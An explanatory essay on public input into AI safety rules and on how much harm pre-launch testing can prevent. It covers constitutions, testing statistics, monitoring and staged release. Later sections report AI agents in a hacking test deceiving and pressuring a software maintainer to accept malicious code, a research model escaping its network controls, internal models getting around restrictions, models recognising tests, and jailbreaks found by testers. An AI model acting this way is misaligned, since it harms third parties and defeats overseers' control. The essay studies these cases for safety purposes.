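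The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts in the finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

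Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's rules and the other Anthropic's. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, and the Anthropic model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Another test measured whether the models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

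Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they rated Anthropic's version slightly higher for harmlessness. The gap was 22 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means raters would prefer Anthropic's version in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it is still awkward for anyone who wants the public to write safeguards, because the raters were trying to provoke harmful answers.

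The experiment did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, so it is unclear whether the accessibility rule explains the improvement on disability. *C3AI* (2025) noted more than a year later that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

According to TIME, Anthropic applied one of the public's principles to the live version of Claude, telling it to make its responses considerate of disabled people and accessible to them. In the experiment, a formula had turned the public's votes into rules, which comes close to Arnstein's delegated power, but Anthropic alone decided which principles to keep for the product. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the company's new constitution, published in January 2026, with advice from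 some outside experts and from Claude.

### What other projects changed

By the end of 2023, some AI companies had hired staff to run public participation projects, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023). In May of that year, OpenAI offered grants of $100,000, and it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams built tools for discussion, voting and public audits of models. OpenAI announced a new team to put public input into its systems, but did not name any change to ChatGPT that resulted from the grants.

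OpenAI was also the "committed audience" for a separate exercise on the dangers of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* recommended that OpenAI test for overreliance on its models and monitor their effects carefully after release. OpenAI's reply in the report takes up less than a page. This role counts as consultation in Arnstein's terms, because the company agreed to listen but did not commit to acting on what it heard.

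In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec. That figure may overstate agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Participants disagreed with the model most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

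OpenAI promised to adopt some of the resulting changes to the Spec, and postponed or rejected others. It did not check the final wording with the participants. The announcement included no test of whether ChatGPT behaved differently afterwards, so the only known change is to the text of the Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of consultation.

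Meta has run its community forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. Participants read briefing materials, talk in online groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, question experts, and complete surveys before and after. The forum with the clearest effect on a product was held in 2022, when more than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds.

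The 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with guiding notifications about AI features, the company's approach to what a chatbot remembers, and a more neutral default style. Only Meta knows how many of these product decisions it would have made anyway.

In 2024 Meta consulted 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They favoured humanlike AI that responds to emotional cues, according to the Stanford lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, which promised updates on what Meta did with the results. Families of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots would probably have given different advice. The emotional warmth that most users enjoy may be dangerous for a few,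 and a cross-section of the public will include very few people who have seen that danger.

Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for a forum on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 people from India and the United States. The participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if they had to ask for final approval. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* does not name any product that changed as a result.

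The British government has tried public consultation too. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, spent time at UK AISI and set up a programme that invited the public to comment on which risks the institute should test for in new models. TIME gives no example of a test added because of the comments.

### Is this only for show?

In most of these projects the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Meta looks for topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", so its forums are unlikely to consider whether a particular chatbot is ready to launch. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its grants, complains that the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. Campaigners also complained that they could comment on drafts of the EU's Code of Practice but had less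 access to the chairs than the developers did.

A company can answer the charge of tokenism by promising in advance to adopt every recommendation that reaches a certain score, or to publish its reasons for refusing. The Anthropic experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules chosen by score. OpenAI took a partial step with its 2025 survey by releasing the participants' answers, which outsiders can compare with the Spec.

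Participation can also become unpaid work for some of the world's richest companies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that research should bring communities tangible benefits and not just extract knowledge from them. Companies can pay people for their time, and Meta already helps participants with childcare, equipment and internet access. But payment does less to help victims who have to describe their abuse again to each new company.

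Some people cannot take part. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) points out that many users of mental health services also live with poverty, unstable housing or low literacy, and that AI developers routinely overlook them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* suggests working with civil society groups and ombudsmen (public officials who handle complaints), who already act for such people. A charity can pass on what hundreds of clients have told it without each of them attending a workshop. But it may misjudge what they want, so a company should still speak to some of them directly.

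### Who speaks for the public?

None of the samples represented everyone the models affect. OpenAI's 2025 participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. The Anthropic experiment included only adults, so it could not show what minors want from a chatbot.

Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a fair reason to start with an imperfect sample, but not to settle for one, because women had to live under those constitutions until they were corrected. For many safeguards, a representative sample is the wrong goal. A company designing a crisis response for suicidal teenagers needs to hear from teenagers who have been in crisis, however few they are.

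Affected groups may also want opposite things. Parents may want an alert whenever a chatbot detects signs of self-harm, while a teenager with a violent father may stop asking for help if the chatbot could alert the father. Polis can find statements that both groups support, but it cannot settle a question on which they have no common position.

Participants in the Anthropic experiment mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. However, many of the statements were general and easy to agree with, such as that an AI should be honest. One of OpenAI's grant teams tried harder subjects, including information about vaccines, and all its American guidelines won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in every session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI from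 answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Someone still has to decide in such cases, and the company should publish the minority's objections along with the decision.

### Would it take too long?

Building trust with a community can take far longer than the few weeks companies often allow for tests before a launch. Surveys are much faster. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, but it asked how they used AI and what they hoped for, not which rules Claude should follow. Landemore suggests starting with a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, then correcting its results through online discussions and, later, citizens' assemblies. She admits that the chatbots' values could distort the first stage.

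A company can also consult people once and use their advice for several launches. Meta says it designed the 2023 forum to give lasting direction. OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, which suggests that old advice can mislead. People's basic values probably change more slowly than their opinions about a particular rule. A standing panel would let a company ask about a new feature without recruiting and briefing a new group.

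### Which safeguards suit this method?

Affected people can contribute most when the harm depends on how people experience it. They can help decide which edits of a real person's photograph are degrading, how a chatbot should respond to a user in despair, when an agent must ask for permission, and how easy it should be for a victim to report abuse. Engineers still have to build and test these safeguards. Parents may know what a warning to a teenager should say but not how to make a model give it several hours into a conversation.

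The public can add little to the technical design of a filter against biological weapons. Few people can tell whether an answer about a virus would help an attacker, and the examples needed to explain the danger could be dangerous too. The public can also add little to protecting a model's weights from thieves or stopping the model from escaping a test environment. Public input has limits even for ordinary content. OpenAI's participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, and did not necessarily consider whether a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes needed expert advice.

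The people affected by filters against weapons include scientists whose legitimate questions the filters block. Claude once refused some requests from America's public health agency. Biologists and doctors could help to decide how many false alarms are tolerable and how researchers can appeal, while security experts decide which details are too dangerous to release.

Deciding how much risk to accept and how long to delay a launch depends partly on values. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. A poll is a weak guide to any particular delay, because respondents neither see the evidence nor have to weigh the benefits of waiting against those of launching. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global citizens' assembly independent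 of companies and governments. Members of an assembly can hear from experts and debate each other before they decide. They would still need technical evaluators to tell them what a model can do, and governments or companies to carry out their decision.

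## How much harm can testing before launch prevent?

Anyone deciding whether to delay a launch, from a company's board to a citizens' assembly, depends on test results. Tests are good at finding common harms that somebody thought to look for, but much worse at finding rare failures or predicting what a determined attacker will manage to do. In 2026, some tests themselves caused security incidents.

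### The steps of a review

Reviewers first name a harm and work out how a model could contribute to it. They then set a capability threshold, measure whether the model reaches it, test the safeguards, fix the faults, test again and decide whether to launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, has sections on most of these steps.

The card covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical for hacking and High for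 biology and chemistry, and Astra High for self-improvement. It still launched both, because even a Critical rating only determines which safeguards a model needs.

A threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower one.

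Testers usually measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI had OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where their safeguards are on. Testers have to examine the safeguards separately, on the version that customers will get.

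SecureBio, one of the outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra, received versions with all, some or none of the biological safeguards, so it could tell which layer had stopped a request. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
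| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The main finding was that an early version of the model, without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would probably not have reached ordinary users. The fix added a second barrier in case the classifiers failed.

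SecureBio had 15 working days between getting access to the model and delivering its final report, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. SecureBio delivered the report on a Friday, and OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday. If SecureBio had found a new fault in the last week, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or release the model with the fault.

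Companies can also run out of time to test again. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards several times after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Under OpenAI's framework, outside testers have no vote in the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

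### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a company runs 10,000 independent tests that fairly represent real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, but it cannot rule out rates up to that limit. With 100 million similar uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures daily.

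Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of clean tests.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate the tests leave open | Failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. Most failures may also be harmless. If one in 10,000 injured somebody, 30,000 failures a day would cause three injuries a day.

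The calculation also makes the tests look more effective than they are. If a company writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, it has run 10,000 tests but may learn little more than it would from the original 100. And it cannot know before the launch what users will ask.

Common failures are much easier to find. If 41% of Grok's images sexualised women, as The New York Times estimated, a test of ten random requests like those users were making would have missed the problem only about once in 200 tries. xAI could have found this fault in an afternoon. Testing can prevent much of this kind of harm if the company acts on the results.

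### Why misuse is harder to estimate

Attackers can get past a filter that stops almost every harmful request, because they can keep trying. If a filter lets through one harmful request in 10,000, an attacker whose software sends 30,000 varied requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they may need far fewer attempts. Once someone publishes a method that works, others can copy it, and the filter's failure rate rises even though the model has not changed.

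Testers try to measure how much skilled work it takes to get past the safeguards, but the result depends on who does the work. Another company found a narrow jailbreak for Fable 5 within days of its launch, although thousands of hours of earlier attacks had produced no universal one.

Estimating the harm a jailbreak would cause is even harder. Nobody knows how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled they are, or how many would give up after the first refusal. Criminals who succeed also have good reason to hide it.

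OpenAI reasonably argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and says it has put barriers along the whole chain. If each of three barriers independently stopped 90% of attackers, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. But someone skilled enough to beat the first barrier is more likely than average to beat the next, so the true figure is probably higher. OpenAI continued its automated attacks on the safeguards after launch, which at least gives it a chance of finding a weakness before criminals do.

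### What the tests leave out

A test covers one version of a model with one set of tools. Grok's image editing, for instance, became much more dangerous once people could use it in public replies on X. Developers also change safeguards between versions. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, and its classifiers block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Both changes may be sensible, but tests of the old safeguards no longer fully apply. A company can test again after a major update, but it could hardly test every tool that customers connect to the model.

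Tests just before a public launch come too late to prevent harm that happens earlier, inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI stopped staff from using it and wrote new tests based on the failures. The company also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself.

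OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. OpenAI was judging its own fix, but the case supports its argument that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

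Testers can examine the published version of an open-weight model, but not the altered copies that people make later. They can estimate how dangerous those copies might be by first removing the model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but somebody may find a better training method after the release.

Tests can also be unlike real use. Models have done well on written biology tests, which suggests that they could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Only about 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those without it completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

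The written tests may therefore have overstated the danger, since knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than those used in the trial.

Tests can also understate risk. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, which a test with one question and one answer will not reveal. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own assessment.

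### When a test goes wrong

In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access and the models' filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

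Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents. They also don't show how often the models would behave this way in public use, where the filters are on. In some runs, a badly written prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents in other runs had the right instructions and still broke the rules. The institute had given the agents no instruction against deceiving real people, because it did not think models trained to behave well needed one.

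Security staff shut down every run within an hour of seeing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun on the 25th. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The institute is now adding live monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access. Tighter limits will make the tests safer but may make them less realistic.

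### OpenAI's pause and its new rules

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also began during a hacking test with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August, OpenAI announced stricter monitoring, with an automatic alert that would reach staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour (Fortune, 2026). If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to pause the training run or test.

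On 20 September a research model found a gap in the network controls of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The job still ran for roughly another two and a half hours, although the August rule implied a pause within about an hour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed, which may explain the delay.

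OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added blocks in two independent layers of its network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways around that restriction.

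The review before internal use matters because staff may connect the model to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which would greatly increase what it can access.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, even if the researchers' program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. A switch this fast would have helped in September if staff had tried to stop the job and could not, but it would have made little difference if they had spent two hours deciding whether to stop it.

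A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of a system are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent. Senior leaders in research and safety would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody answered a high-priority alert in time.

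These rules move the review to an earlier stage, where the incidents of 2026 happened. A single veto also makes it harder for a majority under commercial pressure to overrule a worried colleague. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A persuasive safety case can also rest on tests that missed something. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

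### Staged release, monitoring and recall

A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault before anyone knows about it. Anthropic staged its June launch by releasing Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest version of Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI also staggered the release of GPT-5.6, though at the government's request.

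Early users can reveal faults that are too rare for tests to find reliably. If 10,000 people each use a model 100 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses will appear about ten times on the first day. A set of 10,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. However, a company usually picks early users because it trusts them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals will do. Early access still helps against criminals by giving defenders time to repair their systems before criminals can use the model.

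Monitoring after launch covers all users, including criminals. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for hacking, weapons work and other abuse, and can connect activity across several accounts. That could expose an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces. But monitoring requires the company to examine private conversations, and it only helps if someone acts on the alerts. The Raine family alleges that nobody acted on the alerts about their son's messages.

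A company can recall a model to stop further harm while repairing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a recall cuts off every customer who is using the model harmlessly, and it cannot retrieve a stolen password or remove every copy of a fake photograph. A company will also be more reluctant to switch off a model as more people and businesses depend on it. A staged release makes that decision easier, because the company can pause before many people rely on the model.

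### Are medicines and aircraft good comparisons?

Drug trials, which resemble a staged release, can also miss rare harms. Drug makers test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then often thousands. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, by the same rule of three. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after American regulators approved it, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

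The comparison with drug trials is weaker in other ways. A pill's chemistry stays the same, and its maker tests it against a particular disease in people who resemble future patients. An AI developer keeps changing its model, and customers use it for almost anything. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, whereas people whose hospital is hacked may never have used the model that helped the attacker. Drug trials also take years. A frontier model would be obsolete after that long, so an AI regulator would have to work with much less evidence or slow the whole industry down.

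Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the backups for each one. AI developers also use backups, such as a classifier in case a model fails to refuse a harmful request, but nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and calculate how often it will fail. AI developers also have to defend against hackers who look for the weakest part of a system, while airliner designers worry mainly about accidents and bad weather.

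Aviation also shows what can go wrong with compulsory approval. American regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing. Two crashes then killed 346 people before authorities around the world grounded it in March 2019. A government that made AI testing compulsory would face a similar risk if it relied on developers to explain how their models work. Authorities could at least ground every 737 MAX because airlines knew where each one was, but nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are.
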